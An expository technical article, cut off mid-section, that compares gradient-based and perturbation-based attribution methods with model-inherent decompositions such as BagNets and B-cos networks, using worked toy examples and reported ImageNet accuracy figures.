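# Attribution from a Model's Own Decomposition, Compared with Gradient and Perturbation Methods

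## What an attribution is, and three ways to compute one

An attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a neural network's input, that measure how much each part contributed to one output. For a network that classifies photographs, the parts are pixels or small patches, and people usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture. For a network that processes text, the parts are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. An attribution could show the doctor which region of the scan led to the prediction, and so help the doctor learn the model's strengths and weaknesses.

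The output being attributed is normally a logit, one of the raw scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. A classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand logits for each photograph, one per class. A language model likewise computes one logit for every token that could come next. An attribution concerns a single logit, so the maps for "dog" and "bicycle" on the same photograph can look quite different. Here $f(x)$ is the chosen logit on an input $x$ with parts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and $a_i$ is the attribution score of part $i$.

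Most attributions are post-hoc, meaning that a researcher runs a separate procedure on a finished model. The procedure usually computes gradients, or removes pieces of the input and records the change in the logit. In a smaller body of work, the scores are terms of a sum that the model itself computes on the way to its output, and the attribution is called model-inherent. If a logit of 9 is the sum of 7 from one corner of the picture and 2 from the rest, there seems to be nothing left to estimate. The question is whether a model-inherent attribution locates the evidence better than a post-hoc one.

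### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

"Better" can mean at least two things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A heatmap that neatly covers the dog is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network used the dog and not the lawn behind it. A gap between the two is most dangerous when someone acts on the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome.

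They conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, argues that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that their conclusions can differ from one task or model to the next.

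Jacovi and Goldberg argue that built-in explanations, including model-inherent attributions, should face the same faithfulness tests as any other. They warn against taking at face value Cynthia Rudin's argument that inherently interpretable models give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods do. They cite attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs other tokens when it processes one of them. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness judged by degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs.

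Completeness is a humbler property, and one that anybody can check by addition. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output,

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x),$$

or, in the version that most post-hoc methods aim for, to the difference $f(x)-f(x')$ between the output and the output on some reference input $x'$. This rules out attributions that leave part of the logit unexplained. It does not rule out much else: a method that gave the whole logit to the top left pixel of every photograph would be complete.

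### Gradient methods

Gradient methods start from the one case in which everyone agrees on the answer. In a linear model

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

the contribution of $x_i$ is the product $w_i x_i$, and the constant $b$ belongs to no input. A deep network has no fixed weight per input, but it has a derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the logit changes as $x_i$ changes, and this derivative can stand in for $w_i$. It is also cheap. A forward pass runs the network once from the input to the logit. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the logit back to the input, and yields the derivatives for all the parts at once.

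The plain gradient, or saliency map, uses the derivative alone, often without its sign:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. It measures sensitivity, or how strongly the logit would respond to a small change in $x_i$, rather than how much $x_i$ contributed. Gradient maps are also noisy, which *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) calls their major problem. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of many copies of the input with random noise added, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies.

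Input×Gradient restores the second factor of the linear case,

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

at the same cost as the plain gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observe that it has a hidden reference point, an input of all zeros. So a pixel with the value 0, which is black in the simplest encoding, always scores 0, even if the blackness of a tyre is part of what makes the picture a bicycle.

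Both methods go wrong where the output has levelled off, which the literature calls saturation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, all of it due to the single input. Yet the derivative at $x=1$ is about 0.034, and so is Input×Gradient, because most of the rise happens at smaller values of $x$.

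Sundararajan and colleagues devised Integrated Gradients for this problem. The user chooses a reference input $x'$, for images typically a black one, moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient over the whole line, and multiplies by the distance that each part has travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

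By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the method is complete. On the function $1-e^{-5x}$, it gives the full 0.993. In practice, software approximates the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, each with a forward and a backward pass.

Integrated Gradients requires a reference input, and the model does not determine which one to use. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. From the reference $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. From the reference $(1,0)$, it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ changes along the way. Both results are correct, but they measure changes from different references. The straight-line path from the reference to the input is also a choice. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients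 for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that this path introduces fine texture at the same rate as the main shapes, and so picks up erratic gradients that cause the speckle these maps are known for. Their own path introduces the dominant structure first. Any continuous path between the same two end points gives a complete attribution, but they state that the construction of neither path guarantees a faithful one.

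Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works at a different depth. It is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and pass the results through many layers. The last of these layers holds a stack of feature maps, coarse grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$ that each record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight $\alpha_k$, the average derivative of the logit over the map's $Z$ positions, and adds the weighted maps up:

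$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big).$$

Here $p$ runs over positions in the grid. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so evidence against the class disappears from the map. Software then stretches the coarse grid $L$ to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass that can stop at the last convolutional layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that Grad-CAM in its usual form explains only the end of the network and treats all the convolutional layers as preprocessing, which is considerably easier than tracing the logit back to the pixels. Comparing Grad-CAM with a method that traces the logit back to the input therefore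 compares methods doing two different tasks.

### Perturbation methods

One can also leave the inside of the network alone, change the input, and see what happens to the logit. This needs no gradients, and it works even on a model that a researcher can only query from outside. Occlusion is the oldest and simplest version. The researcher covers a patch $P$ of the image, runs the network again, and records the drop:

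$$a_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced}).$$

Each patch position requires one forward pass. A 16 by 16 pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 27 × 27 positions, so one coarse map takes 729 passes.

The size of the patch matters. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a picture of a bicycle, which is still obviously a bicycle after any single pixel is removed but is much harder to recognize without all the pixels of a wheel. The importance of the wheel therefore can't be found by measuring the importance of its pixels one at a time. Three other methods deal with such joint effects by removing many parts together. Let $z$ be a mask, a list of zeros and ones with $z_i=1$ if part $i$ stays and $z_i=0$ if it is removed, and let $f(x_z)$ be the logit on the masked input.

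Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the logit when only the parts in the set $S$ remain. The score of part $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what part $i$ adds when it joins the parts in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those parts precede it when the parts arrive in random order. So the score is the average of what part $i$ adds over all possible orders. The scores add up to the logit on the full input minus the logit with everything removed. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 parts. Sampling a few random orders takes fewer evaluations, but still many for an image. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000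 parts, so a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network. People who use Shapley values on images therefore tend to work with patches instead of pixels.

LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", replaces the network in the neighbourhood of one input with a linear model. The user draws some number of masks at random, runs the network on each, and fits

$$g(z) = c + \sum_i a_i z_i$$

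to the logits by least squares, giving more weight $\pi(z)$ to masks that leave the input nearly intact. That is, the user minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(x_z)-g(z))^2$, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The coefficients are the attribution. The cost is one forward pass per mask. With one particular choice of weights, no penalty and every possible mask, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values; that is the principle of the popular estimator KernelSHAP.

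RISE, which stands for "randomized input sampling for explanation", skips the regression. With $N$ random masks, each of which keeps a part with probability $p$, the score is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_{z^{(m)}})\,z_i^{(m)}}{p},$$

which is simply an estimate of the average logit over masks that leave part $i$ visible. It takes $N$ forward passes, and since they do not depend on one another a cluster of machines can run them all at once.

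All of these methods depend on what it means to "remove" part of an input. A network for photographs expects a number at every pixel, so something has to replace the removed part. This replacement is called the baseline value. Common choices are black, the average colour, a blurred copy of the image, and new content from a generative model. For text, it may be a special mask token. Each choice gives different scores because each defines absence differently. Some also produce inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to these may reveal little about its normal behaviour. For example, if two inputs were always equal during training, then $(1,0)$ never occurred, but Shapley values and occlusion both require the output there. Rao and colleagues add that a blacked-out patch can still influence the logit through its own shape and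 position. Integrated Gradients has similar problems because its path starts from a baseline and passes through half-faded images. The same problems arise when researchers delete pixels to test attributions.

### Reading the model's own sum

Model-inherent attribution needs neither a path nor a substitute for missing parts. The idea is to write the output as a sum of input terms plus a remainder,

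$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i(x) + r(x),$$

in which every term is a quantity that the network really does add up, and to report the terms. Any network made of linear layers and ReLUs has such a form. For a given input each ReLU is either on, and passes its value through, or off, and passes zero. With that pattern fixed, only a linear function is left, $W(x)x + b(x)$, whose weights and constant depend on the input through the pattern; *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes networks in this way. Srinivas and Fleuret proved the exact identity $f(x) = \nabla_x f\cdot x + \nabla_b f\cdot b$, where $b$ collects all the bias terms, the constants that the layers add. The remainder is the second product. It need not be small: Srinivas and Fleuret found that the constants hidden in normalisation layers, which rescale activations by running averages, are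 often much larger than the explicit ones. If the network has no constants at all the remainder vanishes, and the output is $W(x)x$, which makes the network a dynamic linear model. B-cos networks have that form by design. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so an ordinary trained model already contains a sum that researchers can take apart. In the simplest cases the whole attribution costs one forward and one backward pass.

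### One function, worked through

A function of two inputs is enough to set these methods against one another. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

at the point $(1,1)$. On inputs of 0 and 1 this is the logical "or": the output is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at the other three points. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with the same behaviour to show how gradients and perturbations fail under saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues used the version with one input, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. One can picture two witnesses to the same event, either of whom would have sufficed.

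At $(1,1)$ the ReLU receives $1-1-1=-1$ and outputs 0, so both derivatives are 0. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 leaves the output unchanged at $f(0,1)=1$, and the same holds for $x_2$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both derivatives are 1 for the first half, where $x_1+x_2$ is below 1, and 0 for the second half, so each averages 0.5. For the Shapley value, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5. Grad-CAM does not apply because there are no feature maps.

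| Method (baseline value 0) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Credit outside the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | none |
| Input×Gradient | 0 | 0 | none |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | none |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| LIME, all four masks, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to the intercept |
| RISE, all four masks, $p=½$ | 1 | 1 | none |
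| The network's own active linear map | 0 | 0 | 1 to the constant |

The zero gradients accurately measure sensitivity, because the output is flat around $(1,1)$ and no small change to either input would affect it. Occlusion correctly shows that either input can be removed without changing the output, as long as the other stays. But removing both takes the output from 1 to 0, and adding the two separate occlusion scores cannot reveal that effect.

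Integrated Gradients and Shapley values correctly attribute the whole rise from 0 to 1 to the two inputs together, and split it equally between them. But these scores measure the change from $(0,0)$. If Integrated Gradients starts from $(1,0)$, where the output is already 1, both scores drop to 0.

LIME also gives the two inputs equal scores, but its linear model is inexact, predicting 1.25 at $(1,1)$, where the true output is 1. The scores also depend on how the masks are weighted. If a mask's weight halves with every removed input, each score falls from 0.5 to a third. RISE correctly scores the two inputs equally, but the size of the scores means little on its own, because a third input with no influence would score 0.75, the average output over all masks.

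The last row of the table shows the attribution from the network's own decomposition. With the ReLU off, the output is $0\cdot x_1 + 0\cdot x_2 + 1$, so all the credit goes to the constant 1. This attribution is complete and requires no estimate or choice of baseline, but it doesn't locate any evidence in the inputs. The inputs affected the output by switching the ReLU off, and the linear map that remains doesn't show what switched it off. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this result for the one-input version, where their method gives 1 to the outer constant and 0 to the inner one. They prefer crediting the model's parameters to using input scores that change with the baseline. That is defensible for someone who wants to understand the function, but of little use to the doctor with the scan.

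The constants can be removed by using a ReLU network without biases. The remainder is then zero, and the input terms add up to the whole output. These terms are identical to Input×Gradient. Sarpong and Commey describe Input×Gradient as complete only for linear models, but by Srinivas and Fleuret's identity it is complete for every bias-free ReLU network. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline also gives the same values, because shrinking the input towards zero switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the line. In such a network, the model-inherent attribution therefore equals two of the standard post-hoc ones, and any advantage they have comes from the network's design rather than the formula.

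The network's own sum still gives an input no credit for switching a ReLU on or off. The smaller of two positive numbers is $\min(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, a network with no constants. At $(1,3)$ the ReLU is off and the output is 1, so the network's own sum gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Occlusion gives 1 to each, because setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, and these scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values give each ½. Integrated Gradients agrees with the network's own sum here. Sundararajan and colleagues compared it with Shapley values on this same example and thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

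## Networks built so that their output is a sum over the input

The bias-free ReLU networks in the last example compute exact sums over their inputs, but they aren't designed to make those sums informative. Some researchers have therefore designed image classifiers whose sums are meant to be informative. The simplest design scores small pieces of the image separately and then only averages the scores.

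### BagNets

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets in 2019. They started from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter reads a single position of the layer below, so it cannot spread information sideways. Each position in the last grid of features then depends only on a small square of pixels, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. A linear classifier turns the features at each position into one score per class, and the logit is the average over all $P$ positions:

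$$f(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}s(x_p).$$

Here $x_p$ is the square patch of pixels behind position $p$, and $s$ is the same scoring function everywhere. The attribution of patch $p$ is $s(x_p)/P$. These attributions add up to the logit and, more usefully, each depends only on the pixels inside its patch. If someone paints over a dog's tail, the attributions of patches that do not touch the tail stay the same, and the logit changes by the total change in the others. In a BagNet, then, changing one part of a photograph cannot affect the attribution of a distant part, whereas lowering one input of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ could take away the other's credit.

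This attribution is exact only for whole patches. Within a patch, a BagNet is an ordinary deep network, and the score does not show which of up to 1,089 pixels mattered. The patches also overlap, so anyone who wants a pixel heatmap has to choose how to spread each score over its patch.

The narrow field of view also limits what a BagNet can recognise. One patch may contain a piece of tyre and another a piece of saddle, but the average discards their positions, so the output does not depend on whether the saddle is above or below the wheels. A wheel more than 33 pixels across does not fit in a single 33-pixel patch. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Brendel and Bethge reported that the 33-pixel version puts the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of test photographs, compared with about 93% for a normal ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches,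 accuracy falls to that of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. These results suggest that much of ImageNet requires only local texture. More training would not help a BagNet on a task that depends on how distant parts are arranged.

### From CoDA-Nets to the B-cos unit

A network that processes the whole image at once can't keep the patches separate, but it can still be a dynamic linear model, with the output $W(x)x$. In an ordinary ReLU network, however, the rows of $W(x)$ look like noise to a person. Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele addressed this in 2021 with Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks, or CoDA-Nets. Each unit in a CoDA-Net computes a weight vector $w(x)$ from its input, limits the vector's length to at most 1, and outputs the product $w(x)\cdot x$. The output can't exceed the length of $x$, and it reaches that limit only if $w(x)$ has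 length 1 and points in the same direction as $x$. Training that increases the output therefore turns the weights towards patterns in the input. The unit can't simply copy every input into its weights, because it computes them through a narrow bottleneck that has room only for patterns that recur and help with the task. CoDA-Nets need their own architectures, which makes it hard to reuse designs that other researchers have spent years refining.

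Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, kept the bound on the output but went back to fixed weight vectors. An ordinary neuron computes the product of its weights and its input, which depends on two lengths and an angle:

$$w\cdot x=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,w).$$

Here $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The neuron can give a large output even when the angle is bad, as long as $w$ is long enough. The B-cos unit closes off this route by scaling the weight vector to length 1, $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$. It then multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

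$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=(\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}.$$

Since $\hat w\cdot x=\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,\hat w)$, the size of the output is $\lVert x\rVert\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B}$. A cosine is never larger than 1, so the output is at most $\lVert x\rVert$, which it reaches only when the weights and the input point the same way. The designer chooses the exponent $B$. With $B=1$ the unit is linear, and a larger $B$ shrinks the output more when the weights and the input are misaligned. At an angle of 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, the output is half of $\lVert x\rVert$ for $B=1$ and a quarter for $B=2$.

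For $B=2$ and the input $x=(3,4)$, whose length is 5, a B-cos unit with the weight vector $(1,0)$ computes the dot product 3. The cosine of the angle between the weight vector and $x$ is $3/5=0.6$, so the output is $3\times0.6=1.8$. A unit with the weight vector $(0.6,0.8)$ computes the dot product $1.8+3.2=5$. This vector points in the same direction as $x$, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. Replacing $(1,0)$ with $(10,0)$ would multiply the output of an ordinary neuron by ten but leave the output of the B-cos unit at 1.8.

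The unit's own sum is easy to read. One multiplies the weights by the cosine factor to get the effective weights,

$$\tilde w(x)=\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}\,\hat w ,$$

and the output is $\tilde w(x)\cdot x$. For the aligned unit the contributions are 1.8 from $x_1$ and 3.2 from $x_2$. For the unit with weights $(1,0)$ they are 1.8 and 0.

The contribution map gives $x_2$ a score of 0, even though $x_2$ lowers the output by 1.2 by reducing the alignment. If $x_2$ were 0 instead of 4, the input would be $(3,0)$, the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 3 instead of 1.8. The sums for ReLU networks omit this kind of effect too. Input×Gradient includes it because it also differentiates the cosine factor. On this unit it gives 2.95 to $x_1$ and −1.15 to $x_2$, which also add up to 1.8. The model-inherent attribution and Input×Gradient can therefore differ on B-cos networks, unlike on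 bias-free ReLU networks. On the aligned unit both methods give 1.8 and 3.2, so for a single unit the disagreement disappears as the alignment becomes perfect.

### Collapsing the layers

A B-cos layer is a stack of such units. It multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $\tilde W(a)$ whose rows are the effective weight vectors of the units. If another layer follows, its matrix multiplies the result, and so on up to the logits. Once the input is fixed all these matrices are fixed too, and a product of matrices is a matrix:

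$$f(x)=\tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x .$$

Suppose the two units above form a first layer, and their outputs, 1.8 and 5, feed a second layer with a single unit of weights $(0.6,0.8)$. The dot product is 5.08, the cosine is about 0.956, and the output is 4.86. Multiplying the two matrices gives one row of weights on the original input, about $(0.803,0.612)$. The contributions are $0.803\times3=2.41$ from $x_1$ and $0.612\times4=2.45$ from $x_2$, which add up to 4.86. The share of $x_1$ is larger than in the aligned unit alone because $x_1$ also contributes through the unit with weights $(1,0)$.

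For an image classifier, row $c$ of $W(x)$ holds the weights for class $c$, and the contribution map is the elementwise product

$$s_c(x)=[W(x)]_c\odot x .$$

Adding up the contributions of the colour channels at a position gives the pixel's contribution, and adding up the pixels' contributions gives the logit. One backward pass that treats the cosine factors as constants produces the whole map. The same calculation works for a neuron in any layer as well as for a logit.

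The B-cos unit is nonlinear, so a network of these units needs no ReLU. In 2022 Böhle and colleagues still used two units per neuron in most of their networks and passed on the larger output, a construction called MaxOut. The network remains dynamic linear because, for a given input, only the unit with the larger output contributes.

### Why training aligns the weights

Because each unit's output is bounded, the output of a stack of these layers is bounded too, and it reaches its maximum only if every unit is aligned with its input. Training that rewards large logits therefore rewards alignment in every layer. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which extends the method to most current image architectures, uses binary cross-entropy as the training loss for this reason. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no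 question, so raising the logit of the correct class always lowers the loss. The more common softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, so a network can reduce it by lowering the logits of the wrong classes instead.

A toy problem in two dimensions illustrates the effect. A linear classifier separates a cluster of red points from some other points. Its best weight vector describes the boundary between the groups, so it changes when the other points move, even if the red cluster stays where it is. As $B$ grows, the best weight vector of a B-cos unit turns towards the red cluster and stops depending on the other points, so it represents the class itself rather than the difference between classes.

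The choice of $B$ is a compromise between accuracy and the clarity of the maps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the accuracy of a nine-layer network with MaxOut fell from 93.8% with $B=1.25$ to 93.2% with $B=2$ and 92.4% with $B=2.5$, while the maps became clearer and better localised. Most later work uses $B=2$.

### Keeping the sum complete

Some parts of real architectures, most obviously biases, add terms to the output that $W(x)x$ does not include. Böhle and colleagues remove the biases. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained small B-cos networks with the biases left in and measured how much of the gap between the two highest logits came from them. With batch or instance normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the gap, so a contribution map could be perfectly accurate about the pixels and still miss the main reason the network chose one class over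 the other. With layer normalisation the biases hardly mattered, and with position normalisation they tended to favour the runner-up.

Normalisation layers need more care, because networks are hard to train without them. Such a layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The division is not linear, but the contribution map can treat it like the cosine factor, as one more weight that depends on the input. The learned constant has to be removed. Subtracting the mean can stay if the layer computes the mean from the current input, since the operation is then linear. After training, however, batch normalisation subtracts a running average saved from training, which is also a constant, so the B-cos version omits that subtraction.

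Images enter the network with six colour channels: red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and the same values subtracted from 1. A black pixel is then $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$ instead of $(0,0,0)$, so dark parts such as the bicycle's tyre can contribute to the sum, and every pixel's channels add up to 3. The six channels also give every colour its own direction. With only three, an almost black pixel with a trace of red has the same direction as a bright red one, and alignment fixes the direction of a weight vector but not its length. With six, one can therefore print a row of $W(x)$ as a colour picture, and for a well-trained network the result often resembles the object, down to the colour of a bird's beak.

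Vision transformers cut the photograph into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their attention layers multiply the tokens by a matrix of attention weights, and the network computes that matrix from the same tokens. Böhle and colleagues observe that this is already a dynamic linear operation,

$$\text{Att}(X)=A(X)\,V X=W(X)\,X ,$$

so they take the attention matrix $A(X)$ as given and keep it in the product. The value matrix $V$ and the computation of $A(X)$ stay as they were, and only the projection after attention becomes a B-cos layer. The price is familiar: a token that makes the network attend to another token gets no credit for doing so. The same treatment of attention later made B-cos language models possible.

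The contribution maps of B-cos vision transformers are not strictly complete. A transformer has no built-in information about where its tokens lie, so it starts by adding a learned position vector to each token. Part of the logit comes from these vectors and cannot be assigned to any pixel. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it did not make the maps worse in their experiments.

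### Biases made from the edges of the picture

Some B-cos networks without bias parameters, including a ResNet-18, learned to use the image border as a substitute. Their contribution maps highlighted the border whatever the image showed. Every image has a border, so a feature that responds to it supplies a constant signal, which acts as a bias.

In these networks, the edges of the image made a large positive contribution to every class, and features of the object made negative contributions to every class except the correct one. The answers were correct and the maps accurately reflected the calculation, but a map for the class "dog" would highlight the top edge of the photograph. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average logit of all the classes from each logit, the shared edge contributions cancelled and the maps highlighted the object again.

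They suspect the loss function. Binary cross-entropy with 1,000 classes rewards strongly negative logits for 999 of them, so the network reduces its loss more by using evidence against the wrong classes than by using evidence for the right one. The training code already included a first countermeasure, but it was not enough on ImageNet. The code adds the constant $\log\frac{1}{C-1}$ to each logit before turning it into a probability, where $C$ is the number of classes. A logit of 0 then gives a probability of exactly $1/C$, so a network without evidence starts from an even guess and has little to gain from pushing the wrong classes down further.

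The second change replaced the usual targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A probability of 0 would require an infinitely negative logit. The new target for the wrong classes is $1/C$, which a network reaches when the logit is exactly 0. Negative logits now increase the loss, as positive ones do, so the loss is lowest when the weights for a wrong class are orthogonal to the input. With these targets, the maps concentrated on the objects. The attribution was exact for both networks, but only the second gave a usable explanation.

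### What it costs in accuracy

On ImageNet, the loss in accuracy varies a great deal with the architecture. Böhle and colleagues trained the older convolutional networks in the usual way, for 90 or 100 epochs (passes over the data). The B-cos ResNet-50 classified 75.9% of the test photographs correctly, 0.2 percentage points less than the conventional one, and the largest loss in this group was 2.0 points. Training for 600 epochs raised the B-cos ResNet-50 to 79.5% but helped the conventional network more, widening the gap to 1.4 points. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, lost 5.0 points in its Tiny version and 4.4 in its Base version. A proposed explanation, plausible but untested, is that other researchers had carefully tuned the training schedule for the conventional ConvNeXt.

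Small vision transformers lost the most accuracy. The smallest, ViT-Ti, fell by 10.3 points to 60.0%, and the next size, ViT-S, fell by 5.2. ViT-B and ViT-L lost 0.9 and 0.7 points. Adding four convolutional layers in front of the transformer brought the large models level with their conventional counterparts, at +0.3 and −0.1 points.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the missing bias terms rather than from the alignment. When Böhle and colleagues also trained the older conventional networks without biases, the B-cos versions scored between 0.6 points lower and 6.2 points higher. The 6.2-point gain probably overstates their advantage. It comes from ResNet-101, whose conventional version lost about 7 points without biases, apparently because the training schedule no longer suited it.

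### Converting a trained network: B-cosification

Until 2024 anyone who wanted a B-cos network had to train it from scratch, which rules out the largest models for almost everybody. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from a trained conventional network instead. They first rewrite it as a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases, without changing any of its outputs. The only part that takes some thought is the first layer, which expects three colour channels. Conventional networks subtract the average colour from each channel and divide by the standard deviation. If a red value becomes $r'$, its counterpart $1-r$ becomes $-r'$. So one can halve the old weights for the three original channels, use the same halves with a minus sign for the three new ones, and get the old result:

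$$\tfrac{w}{2}\,r'+\left(-\tfrac{w}{2}\right)(-r')=w\,r' .$$

The ReLUs stay, since a ReLU is a MaxOut whose second unit always outputs 0. The weight vectors also keep their trained lengths, although the original argument for alignment assumes unit length. Without it, an output can exceed $\lVert x\rVert$ and a unit can again increase its output through longer weights. Arya and colleagues note that a batch normalisation layer cancels any rescaling of the layer before it, so the lengths make no difference where such a layer follows. Where none follows, they justify keeping the lengths by the fact that it works in practice.

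Raising $B$ from 1 to 2 and setting all the biases to 0 then changes what the network computes. Afterwards, the network trains again on the labelled ImageNet photographs for up to 90 epochs. Raising $B$ gradually, making $B$ a learned parameter and letting the biases decay over time all gave about the same accuracy on a ResNet-18, so the method makes each change in a single step.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Conventional | B-cos from scratch, 90 epochs | B-cosified |
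|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| ViT-L with convolutional layers in front | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

Conversion nearly eliminates the smallest transformer's loss in accuracy. Across the architectures that Arya and colleagues tried, the converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. They also reached the accuracy of those networks about five times faster, except for the two largest transformers with convolutional layers in front, which never reached it.

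Five of the twelve converted networks also beat the conventional networks they came from, but they had up to 90 extra epochs of training, so conversion may not account for the whole gain. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned the same way with $B$ left at 1 gained a point over the original, about half the gain from full conversion. Conversion saves a great deal of computation, but the comparison with training from scratch leaves out the long schedule. A B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch for 600 epochs reached 79.5%, well above the 77.3% of the best converted ResNet-50.

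Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space and can therefore classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". They trained the converted image network without labels to reproduce the original's outputs on either ImageNet photographs or three million web images. Without further training on the target classes, the version trained on ImageNet averaged 47.2% on a group of natural-image benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the original.

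### Copying a teacher layer by layer: ALOE

For transformers, training on labels turned out to be the weakest part of the method. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presented ALOE, which trains the converted network only to imitate the original. The original is a frozen teacher, and the student is a copy of it converted to use $B=2$ and no biases. Both receive the same unlabelled photographs. The student learns to match the direction of the teacher's final representation of the image, and also the direction of every token's representation at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network. A further term keeps the overall size of each weight matrix near the teacher's, because the weights could otherwise grow without limit in long training runs.

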